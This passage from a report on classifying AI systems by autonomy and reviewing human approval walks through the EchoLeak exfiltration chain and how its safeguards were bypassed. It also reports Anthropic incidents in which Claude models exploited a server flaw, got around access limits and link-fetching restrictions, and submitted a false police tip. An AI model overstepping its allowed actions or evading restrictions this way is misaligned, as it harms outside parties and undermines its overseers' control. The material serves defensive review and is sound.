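4. The employee's software tries to load the picture as soon as the answer appears, which sends the data to the attacker.

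Microsoft had defences at several of these points. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and the software could load pictures only from approved sites. The researchers got past all of them. The list of approved sites failed because it included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses. Reviewers should therefore check whether anything on such a list can forward a request elsewhere.

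Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. The public learned of it on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system seems too strong. The only known theft was the researchers' own demonstration, and Willison lists similar exploits against production systems going back to April 2023. Suppliers fixed almost all of those promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. This is encouraging for anyone listing exits, because closing one is often easier than making a model ignore every planted instruction.

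### When a system can reach more than anyone intended

Even a careful list of exits may be incomplete if it covers only those the designers had in mind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four categories of actions that Claude models took on real websites and servers: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

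A web form is the simplest example of a point where actions leave the system. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. On 18 July the model submitted a tip falsely suggesting that it might have seen someone connected with the case. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

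Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. Most accounts say the company told the police on 7 October, though Anthropic's own note gives the 8th. The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, so the harm was small, partly through luck.

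Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to persistence, its term for Claude working around an obstacle instead of stopping. It explains the false tip differently, saying the model seems to have been producing example content without meaning to mislead anyone. Reviewers therefore can't rely on spotting bad intentions, because an action may do harm without them.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny, it has also built tooling that blocked every described case in tests, taken some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and begun moving internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment. It is also changing its training. It remains unclear how common the behaviour was. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts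 web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. The review was still under way when Anthropic published the report.

A system's actions may be able to leave it by more routes than anyone intended. A single tool, such as a browser, can submit almost any public form on the web. Reviewers also need to test whether a system believed to be offline actually is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected supposedly isolated tests to the internet.

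According to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary of the October report (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. Clearer instructions would help, but software should enforce the boundaries. The shop's developers can block all outside connections except those to the carrier, the mail server and the payment company. They can then try to reach a harmless site outside that group from the machine that runs the system. If the request succeeds, the list of exits is wrong.

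### Joining entries to exits

With both lists on the map, the reviewer can look for dangerous combinations. Willison calls one the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. A system with all three can leak its owner's data to anyone who gets an instruction into the content it reads. EchoLeak exploited all three through the company's files, strangers' emails and an image that loaded automatically.

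People can assemble the combination without noticing, because each part is useful and may come from a different supplier. A single connector can also supply all three parts. Willison's example is the official connector for GitHub, a code-hosting site. It let a model read public issue reports that anyone could file, open private code, and propose changes that exposed that code to an attacker.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An attacker who tricks version C into paying a refund steals money, perhaps without learning anything private. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers a wider range of attacks. It draws on both Willison's idea and a rule that developers of the Chromium browser follow, and it concerns three properties:

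- Untrusted input: the agent can process content from sources that nobody has reason to trust.
- Sensitive access: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- Outside effect: it can change something or communicate externally.

Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session. A new session begins with a fresh context window, so the model no longer has the earlier text in its input. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously and needs supervision, through either a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

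Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's private details, so it asks for confirmation before it books or pays, and it does not visit web addresses it composed itself. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms, but it runs in an isolated browser without the user's saved logins. An internal coding agent can change production systems, so its developers filter what it reads by who wrote it. An agent can also switch pairs during a session if the switch blocks the attack. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

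Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison's post about the rule, also discusses a test that justified this caution. It covered 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, most of whose developers had reported near-zero attack success. Attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and human attackers beat all 12. Models have improved since then, but not enough to make the rule unnecessary.

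### Applying the rule to the shop

All three versions of the shop's system read customers' emails and order records, so they all have untrusted input and sensitive access. How each one is classified depends on where its actions leave the system.

| Version | Outside effects | Result under the Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| A | None by design, but the model can put text into carrier searches | Passes once the developers control the searches |
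| B | Replies and refunds after confirmation; carrier searches without it | Confirmation counts as supervision for replies and refunds, but not for searches |
| C | Replies, refunds and carrier searches, all without confirmation | Fails: it needs supervision or a new design |

The carrier search is a minor way for data to leave the system, since the carrier already has the customer's name and address. But the model could send the carrier text from other orders, and somebody who had gained access to the carrier's site could read it. Ordinary software can prevent this by building the search from the tracking number in the order record, with no text from the model. The developers also need to stop pictures from loading in suggested answers and drafts.

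Version C is harder to fix. The £100 limit reduces the damage from a bad refund but doesn't check whether a refund is right, so it isn't supervision. Reading only trusted senders' emails would satisfy the rule, but a customer service system has to read emails from strangers. Without access to order records, the system could still answer questions about opening hours and the returns policy, which might be useful for the simplest emails.

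For refunds, the developers could split the work into two sessions. The first reads the email and has no outside effect. Ordinary software passes on only the order number, checked as in the redesign of version A, and a category, such as "late parcel", from a fixed list. The second session starts with an empty context and receives the order number, the category, the price, the promised delivery date and the carrier's status, reduced to "delivered", "in transit" or "lost". It has sensitive access and can issue a refund, which is an outside effect, but it receives no free text from the customer or the carrier.

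The split works only if nothing else passes between the sessions. If the first session also wrote a summary of the complaint for the second, the summary could include a planted instruction. The customer can still make a false claim about a parcel, as customers could before the shop used AI, so the refund rules have to allow for that.

### What the rule leaves out

Meta says that satisfying the rule does not make an agent safe in general. The rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, invented facts, excessive permissions or spam, or less serious results of prompt injection such as a misleading answer. Supervision can also fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security principles, especially least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions it needs. It also expects the rule to fit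 some popular uses badly, such as background work where stopping for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

Willison initially welcomed the rule as the best practical advice available, but later updated *New prompt injection papers* with an objection. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe, but Willison argued that this combination can cause harm even without private data or sensitive systems. An exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

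The false police tip supports this objection. The model was reading arbitrary web pages and submitting forms, much like Meta's research assistant, and it needed no private data to send the police a false statement. Meta did not set out to prevent cases like this one, where nobody had attacked the model, but a reviewer who applied only the "two out of three" test would have approved the arrangement.

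The other pairs can also cause harm. An internal coding agent that reads only trusted material can still delete the wrong database. Version A of the shop's system, with its side-effect exits closed, can still show staff a false suggestion planted by a customer, and staff may act on it. The rule works well for finding designs that need to change, but reviewers learn much less from a pass than from a failure.

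Memory is another problem because the rule counts properties within one session. A reader's published notes on Meta's post, also headed *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), raise the question of whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. In a review it should, because saved notes can carry a planted instruction into a later session. If version A saved notes and a later session with a refund tool read them, each session might still pass the rule on its own. The reviewer should list every write to memory as an exit from one session and an entry point to the next.

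## Deciding whether a system is advisory, assistive or agentic

With the workflow map finished and the exit points listed, a reviewer can class most systems quickly:

1. Go through the exit points and keep the ones that the model's output can trigger. If none remain, the system is advisory.
2. For each exit that remains, find out whether a person approves every action there before it takes effect. If the answer is yes for all of them, the system is assistive.
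3. If even one exit lets an action through without that approval, the system is agentic.

The model's output triggers an exit if changing the output could change what happens outside the system without a person carrying out the action. This applies whether the model calls a tool or ordinary software acts on the model's answer. If the shop's mail server automatically thanks every customer for their email, that message doesn't affect the system's class, because the model can't change it.

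An answer on the screen of the person who asked for it doesn't count as an exit, because otherwise every chatbot would be agentic. This distinction is less clear for a public chatbot, since customers may rely on what it tells them about refunds as much as they would on an email. The classification won't reflect that reliance, so the reviewer has to account for it when weighing the consequences. A request that only fetches information counts as an exit if the model can put private data into the request, or if the request can change something in the system that receives it.

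The approval in the second step has to meet four conditions. A person gives it, not another model. It covers the particular action with its final details, such as the amount and the recipient. It comes before the action takes effect, and silence doesn't count as approval. Finally, software enforces it. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) describes a suitable gate, a component that intercepts every proposed action, shows it to a person and forwards only what the person approves. A model that has only been told to ask first has no such gate, and a planted instruction may override what it was told.

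Utah's proposed law on clinical AI, which the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted on 24 November 2026, has useful wording for the second condition. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), "meaningful review" under the draft requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient.

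A system is harder to classify when a person approves a whole plan. Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts this on a separate level from approval of single actions. In one of his examples, a person approves a workflow for a set of customer requests and the AI then works through the queue. That system is agentic, because nobody has seen the individual replies. But if the plan lists 40 refunds with names and amounts, and software limits payment to those 40, the system is assistive, because the person has approved each refund.

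### The two boundaries

Medicine illustrates both boundaries well. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels for AI that supports clinical decisions. The table adds an invented example, a hospital system that deals with antibiotics.

| Level | Liu and Liu's name | What the system does with an antibiotic | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the patient's allergies and test results | Advisory |
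| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a drug and dose, and the doctor enters the order | Advisory |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fills in the order, which goes to the pharmacy when the doctor signs it | Assistive |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Renews an existing order alone, within fixed limits | Agentic |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Changes the treatment over several days as results arrive | Agentic |

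Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the "action-enablement boundary". Beyond it, the system prepares actions that a computer can execute, and each action needs explicit, informed authorisation for the specific case. The doctor makes the decision at both levels. At A1 the doctor has to select the patient, the drug and the dose, and may notice a mistake at any of those points, whereas at A2 the order is already complete and the doctor only has to click once to release it.

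Unlike an A1 system, an A2 system has a connection through which it can place orders, so a fault in the approval software could send an order that nobody signed. Reviewers of an assistive system therefore have to examine the approval software as well as the recommendations.

The step from A2 to A3 is the "delegation boundary", beyond which the system may act on a case without a person authorising it at the time. Somebody has still approved the general rule, for example that the system may renew certain antibiotics for up to three days. If the rule is wrong for patients with kidney disease, the system will apply it to each of them until somebody notices.

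Several other writers consider delegation the more important step. In a short article for SANS, a cyber security training organisation, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser calls the move from supervised to conditional action the biggest jump in authority. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places its critical transition between advice and delegated execution. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* distinguishes drafting a set of orders for a clinician's approval from placing an order autonomously.

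This agreement rests on expert judgement, since none of these writers measured how much risk rises at the boundary. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of their levels, including whether different reviewers would assign the same level to a given system.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, imagine two agents, one that can earn money on its own and one that can do so only once its user gives a simple approval. They argue that the two carry similar risks in practice, which is a reason not to put too much weight on the boundary between assistive and agentic systems. An approval step justifies a class with lighter review only to the extent that the person might refuse.

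### One class for the system or one for each kind of action

Most systems do several things. A reviewer can class the whole system by its most powerful action, or class each kind of action separately.

Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, takes the separate approach. The matrix is a table in which security teams record how much authority they have given their AI agents. It divides actions into Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete, and each kind gets one of five levels:

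- Manual: a person does all the work.
- Advisory: the AI recommends and a person acts.
- Supervised: the AI acts after a person approves each action.
- Conditional: the AI acts within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions.
- Independent: the AI acts alone, and a person audits its actions afterwards.

One of Zeltser's sample rows covers an agent that clears out old firewall rules, which control the traffic that may enter or leave a network. Reading the rules is at the Independent level. Turning off rules unused for 90 days is Conditional because an engineer can turn them back on. Permanently deleting rules is Supervised, so an engineer approves each deletion.

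A single label would leave out most of this detail. The system is agentic because it turns rules off without approval, and it would still be agentic if it also deleted them without approval. Requiring approval for deletions would therefore not change its class.

Separate classes only work if reviewers can tell the kinds of action apart. Zeltser classifies an action as a Write if the AI can reverse every change itself, in the same system and with the authority it already has. If any change fails this test, the action is a Delete. Cutting an infected computer off the network is a Write because the AI can reconnect it. Zeltser counts quarantining a suspicious file as a Delete because recovery depends on a saved copy that the security product discards after a set number of days.

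Liu and Liu also classify at a fine grain, treating each pair of task and action separately within the workflow where the hospital uses the system. One system might therefore be at A1 for choosing a drug and at A3 for booking the follow-up appointment. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in clinical care, supports reporting several dimensions of autonomy because a single label can hide differences in decision support, movement and human oversight.

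The case for classing the system as a whole is that its actions can combine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may chain tools in unexpected sequences, which can turn minor errors into major failures. For example, an accounts agent might be allowed to edit suppliers' details without approval but need a manager's approval for every payment. An attacker who hides an instruction in an invoice could have the agent change a supplier's bank account number, then wait for a manager to approve an ordinary-looking payment to that supplier. A reviewer who assessed the two actions separately could easily miss this risk.

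*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) argues that when AI is connected to machinery, the complete loop from perception through decision to action should be governed as a single unit. A machine that repositions patients may move exactly as instructed and still hurt someone because its camera misjudged where an arm was.

Reavis leaves open how a system could have several levels without making the scheme unwieldy. A workable answer is for the reviewer to class each kind of action, record the results, and give the system the highest class among them. An organisation with 300 AI systems can then sort its register by one label, and each system's reviewer can still see which actions made it agentic.

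The system's class follows the highest level because it describes what can happen when nobody steps in. Zeltser's rule for combined actions uses the lower level because it determines when a person must step in. Both choices err on the side of caution. Under Zeltser's rule, an action that both changes a system and notifies an outsider needs a person's approval if Write is Conditional and Send is Supervised.

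### What a system is able to do and what it may do

A highly capable system can have very little authority. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that scores capability and allowed autonomy separately. Capability runs from C1, a model that recognises patterns when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1, where a person does the task and uses the AI for parts of it, to A5, where the organisation has handed over authority within set policies.

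A system's capability sets a ceiling on its allowed autonomy. Reviewers choose a level at or below that ceiling based on the potential impact, whether people can reverse the system's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

These A levels have the same labels as Liu and Liu's but different definitions. At ExxonMobil, A2 means the system only gives advice, while in Liu and Liu's scheme it means the system executes an action after a person confirms it. A review file that records only "A2" therefore doesn't show whether the system can act or only advise.

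Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil deliberately runs with less autonomy than they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and carry out the whole job, which puts it at C4, but the company runs it at A3, under supervision. A badly chosen repair could corrupt the data that other systems rely on.

The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It searches databases, reads engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes, which amounts to C3. The company allows it only to advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well and there is no independent record to check the system's conclusions against.

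The second system is advisory by the procedure above, however skilled it is. The first, the repair system, is harder to classify because ExxonMobil's A3 covers both actions that a person approves and actions taken without approval, provided that people can reverse them or other measures limit the damage. If the repair system takes any action without approval, it is agentic.

"Permission" can also mean either a rule in a document or a setting in software, and the class has to depend on the software setting. Reavis gives the example of a policy that an AI should modify only development systems. He calls the policy meaningless if the AI has access to production and nothing stops it from acting there.

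The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the case of a service agent that drafts replies and routes requests. Its designers intend it only to draft, but certain reply and routing actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a request as resolved. During a busy period the agent closes requests this way, so some clients get incomplete service and employees have to reopen their cases. The system was assistive at most according to its design document, but it was agentic in practice because the ticketing system let it close requests. In the guide's safer version, the agent cannot change a request's status, and it pauses and alerts staff if it tries.

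### Five hard cases

The procedure is easy to apply to a tool called "issue refund". Other designs take more thought.

Feng and colleagues use a research agent as their running example. Its user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and at their highest level the agent finds sources, analyses data and writes a report without any help. The report is only advice, but the system is agentic because it has a web browser and can run code, which may let it submit a form or put something from the user's files into a web address.

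The developers could make the agent advisory without reducing its freedom to choose what to read. They would have to block forms and logins, run the code on an isolated machine, and keep private data away from any part that can contact the web. The agent could still follow thousands of paths, which would put it at the top of NVIDIA's scale of path freedom, but it could not act on what it found.

A coding assistant that asks the developer for approval before each command is assistive. Some of these tools let the developer turn approval off, which makes them agentic. If any employee can change the setting, the organisation should either class the product as agentic for everyone or lock the setting centrally.

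The classification may be different if the assistant works in an isolated copy of the code with no network access, because its commands then affect nothing outside the copy. The exit point is when its changes are merged into the shared code. If a person must approve each set of changes before the merge, the system is assistive. The reviewer needs to confirm that no other program runs the copy before then.

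In the third case, another program acts on a model's summary. Suppose a bank's model summarises complaints and ends each summary with a recommended action. The model has no tools, so its developers call it advisory. A year later, another team writes a program that reads the last line and freezes the account whenever it finds the word "fraud". Although the model hasn't changed, the combined system is now agentic because the model's output triggers a consequential action without anyone's approval.

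The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar problem with a purchasing agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs without question, so a compromise of the purchasing agent can spread to them. The reviewer has to ask the owners of all programs that receive the model's output what the programs do with it, and include on the map any that act on it.

The fourth case is a score that determines whose application a person sees. Suppose a benefits office receives 500 applications a week, a model scores them by urgency, and staff work down the list. If staff finish the list each week, the score affects only the order, and the system is advisory. If they can read only 100 a week and new urgent applications keep going to the top, 1,600 of the 2,000 applications received in four weeks will still be unread. Some applicants may miss a deadline or never hear back.

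At that point the score determines who gets help, and no person approves the outcome for those at the bottom of the list, so the system is agentic even though its only output is a number. A reviewer can test for this by asking what happens to a case that nobody opens. Liu and Liu record influence over decisions separately from the authority to act, which helps with milder versions of this problem. The Government of Canada also warns that busy employees may start to treat rankings as decisions, so a reviewer should look at how staff use the list as well as how the designers meant them to use it.

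The last case is a system that sends a message unless someone cancels it within ten minutes. This resembles level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it is agentic because the message goes out unread if everyone is at lunch. The delay is a worthwhile safeguard, but failing to cancel a message isn't the same as approving it. If a member of staff first presses "send" and then has ten minutes to change their mind, the system is assistive, because someone approved the message before it left.

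### Classing the three versions of the shop's system

For the shop, the procedure gives a class for each kind of action and one for each version.

| Exit point | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a customer | Staff write and send it: advisory | Staff confirm each one: assistive | The system sends it alone: agentic |
| Refund | Staff make it: advisory | Staff confirm each one: assistive | The system pays up to £100 alone: agentic |
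| Whole system | Advisory | Assistive | Agentic |

The table assumes that the developers have closed the side exits through carrier searches and linked pictures. If these were left open, even version A would be agentic under a literal reading of the procedure. Closing them takes an afternoon's programming, so it makes more sense to fix version A and classify it again than to give it the same review as version C.

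Suppose the shop then requires confirmation for refunds in version C but still lets it send replies on its own. The system remains agentic, but its refunds become assistive. The reviewer can spend less time on the payment tool and more on the replies, which might include promises of refunds that staff would have to honour.

### How the published scales compare

An organisation that already uses a published scale can keep it, but needs to know where its levels fall in this classification. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also distinguishes three forms of human oversight. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that a person "in the loop" approves actions before they occur, while a person "on the loop" monitors them and can intervene. "Out of the loop" means no human review. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI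 Systems* dates the advice to 20 August 2026 and notes that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

| Class | Feng and colleagues' user roles | AWS scopes | Government of Canada levels | Reavis's levels for the Cloud Security Alliance | NCSC oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Operator, if the agent only suggests | 1: no agency | 1: assistive | 0: no autonomy | No term, as the system takes no action |
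| Assistive | Operator, if the user approves each action | 2: prescribed agency | 2: semi-autonomous | 1: assisted | In the loop |
| Agentic | Collaborator, consultant, approver, observer | 3: supervised agency; 4: full agency | 3: high autonomy; 4: adaptive autonomy | 2: supervised; 3: conditional; 4: high autonomy; 5: full autonomy | On the loop, or out of the loop |

Reavis offered these levels for discussion, so they are not an official standard of the Alliance.

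The AWS and Government of Canada scales both use scheduling a meeting as an example, and their first three levels correspond to the advisory, assistive and agentic classes. At the lowest level, the system finds times when people are free and leaves the booking to a person. At the second, it prepares the invitation and waits for approval. At the third, it books the meeting from a general instruction.

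The procedure and AWS's scopes differ at scope 4, which AWS reserves for systems that start work by themselves. Its example is a scheduler that reads meeting notes, finds that the group agreed to meet again and sends the invitation without anyone asking. Scopes 1 to 3 all begin with a person's request. A scheduler that reads the notes unprompted but waits for approval before sending the invitation is assistive under the procedure, but it doesn't fit naturally into any of AWS's scopes.

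The shop's version C is similarly hard to classify because it starts whenever an email arrives, with no request from staff. It belongs in scope 4, alongside far more powerful systems, if the email's arrival counts as a condition that starts the system, but in scope 3 if the customer counts as the person making the request. The reviewer should record which interpretation they chose.

Canada's fourth level depends on adaptation instead. The system monitors changes in people's availability and "proposes or executes" a new time within set limits. Under the procedure, a system that only proposes the change is assistive and one that executes it is agentic, so a system at Canada's level 4 could be in either class.

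Feng and colleagues' roles are the hardest to convert to these three classes because they describe how much the user takes part, not what the agent can affect. The restricted research agent described above is advisory, but it could fall under their highest level, where the user is an observer. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent. That agent's approval may fit their operator role, but it doesn't make a system assistive, because a person must give the approval.

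Reavis's level 2 covers approval of plans and batches. Most systems at this level are agentic, but those that carry out an exact list of approved actions are assistive.

The NCSC's terms describe oversight of an activity, so one system can need several of them. A scheduler may send invitations to colleagues while a person monitors it, but wait for approval before inviting anyone outside the company. Its owner could truthfully say it has a human in the loop, but a reviewer who relied on that description alone would classify it wrongly.

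The word "assistive" causes the most confusion. On Canada's scale, it means a system that only suggests. In Utah's draft, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, it covers systems that write notes or propose diagnoses, as long as every clinical action waits for a licensed provider's "affirmative decision". Utah's definition therefore spans both the advisory and assistive classes in this report. Converting a level from any of these scales has to start from its definition, because the same name may mean something else here.

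### Common misclassifications

Product names are just as unreliable. As of June 2025, Feng and colleagues classed Microsoft Copilot at the operator level, but GitHub Copilot Agent two levels higher, at consultant. They classed OpenAI's Operator at collaborator, one level above operator. A supplier may also sell a chatbot with no tools as an "agent" because the word is fashionable.

It is also a mistake to classify a system by its model's skill. A better model may make fewer errors, but it gains no authority unless someone connects a tool or removes an approval step. Test results can also be mistaken for a measure of authority. Feng and colleagues propose an evaluation that starts with no help from the user and adds help until the agent reaches a target success rate. An agent that reaches the target without help on every task gets the highest level. The result is useful for showing how much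 help an agent needs, but a hospital may still require a doctor to sign every order from an agent that needs no help.

If staff confirm 990 of a shop's 1,000 replies each day and the system sends the other ten on its own, the system is agentic, and those ten are the ones to examine. Some teams instead classify such a system by how it handles most replies.

Safeguards can mislead a reviewer in the same way. A spending limit, an undo button or a quarantine reduces the harm from a bad action but doesn't require a person to approve the action first. Zeltser warns that if safeguards could change an action's class, any team could reclassify a dangerous action by adding a way to recover from it. If the quarantine then failed, the record would not show what the AI was able to do.

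Reviewers often classify a system by its planned design rather than by how it runs. Zeltser advises teams to start by recording how each workflow runs today. If a system supposedly waits for approval, a team can check by leaving a harmless proposed action unanswered overnight in a test account. If the action has gone through by morning, the system is agentic.

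## Checking whether human approval works

Leaving a proposed action unanswered overnight shows whether the software waits for a person's approval, but not whether the person would ever refuse. Version B of the shop's system is assistive because staff confirm every reply and refund. If they confirm everything, customers and attackers get much the same results as they would from version C, after a short delay.

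### What approval needs in order to count

Approval is a safeguard only if the approver sees the actual action, has the knowledge and time to judge it, can refuse without penalty, and decides before the action takes effect.

The shop's staff need to see the amount, the recipient and the full message, taken from the tool call that will run. A summary written by the model isn't enough, because a planted instruction can alter the summary as easily as the refund. The screen should also show the customer's email as plain text, which would expose an instruction hidden in white text on a white background.

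Approvers also need enough knowledge to spot a mistake and a reason to object to it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the automation company Dayos uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. For moderately serious jobs, about 30% of the total, the agent proposes a fix and a qualified engineer approves it. For the simplest 60%, the employee who made the request confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer later audits a sample. This is fine for a password reset, but the simple jobs also include requests for access to systems, and an employee who has just asked for access is unlikely to reject a proposal to grant it.

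Penalties for refusing are often accidental. Suppose approving an AI's draft email takes one click, while refusing it means spending five minutes writing a reply by hand. If a manager counts how many emails each person clears, every refusal makes that person look slower.

The overnight test already covers the last condition.

### How users supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how closely people supervise an agent when given the choice. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default but let them switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

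More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

Anthropic also studied agents that its customers had built, using a sample of 998,481 tool calls for much of the analysis. People had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and manual checks found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper bounds. But customers may also have people check the work later, which Anthropic can't see.

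Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the work, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. It argues that rules requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that what matters is whether people are in a position to intervene.

The data fit this reading and others. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that its default settings push new users towards approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead emphasises that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

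The reasons for interrupting also weaken the case. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they step in with context or a correction in about 3% of turns. Nobody knows how many turns needed that kind of help, so the study can't show how often users failed to step in when they should have.

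Monitoring also works best where people can undo an agent's actions, which makes it better suited to code than to most other work. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through a bad edit, test the result and discard it, but a shop assistant who notices a bad email as it goes out can only send an apology.

### How often people refuse a dangerous command

Six months later, Anthropic published a direct test of step-by-step approval, and the results were poor. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they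 were being evaluated, but not on what.

Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so people working on their own projects might be more careful. Anthropic also had a product to promote, auto mode, which sends each action to an automated classifier instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both checks would have blocked 943.

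Auto mode makes Claude Code agentic, because a classifier approves its actions instead of a person. On these figures, it is also safer than the assistive setting it replaces, so an organisation that assumes assistive systems are safer would choose the less safe option here. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably harmless ones that the user didn't like, but the gap suggests that people consider a few large decisions more carefully than hundreds of small ones.

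### Experiments with clinicians

Even doctors, who have far more training for their decisions than most people who approve an AI system's actions, accept wrong advice. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contradictory information. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

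Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

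That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given the altered advice were also 18.3 points less likely to put the right diagnosis first. These averages include the three cases without errors, so the effect on the three with errors was probably larger.

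Good AI advice can still prevent more errors than it causes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

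However, the sources seemed to lead some physicians to abandon correct answers. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, a draft that quotes the returns policy may be harder to reject than one that doesn't, even if the quotation is irrelevant.

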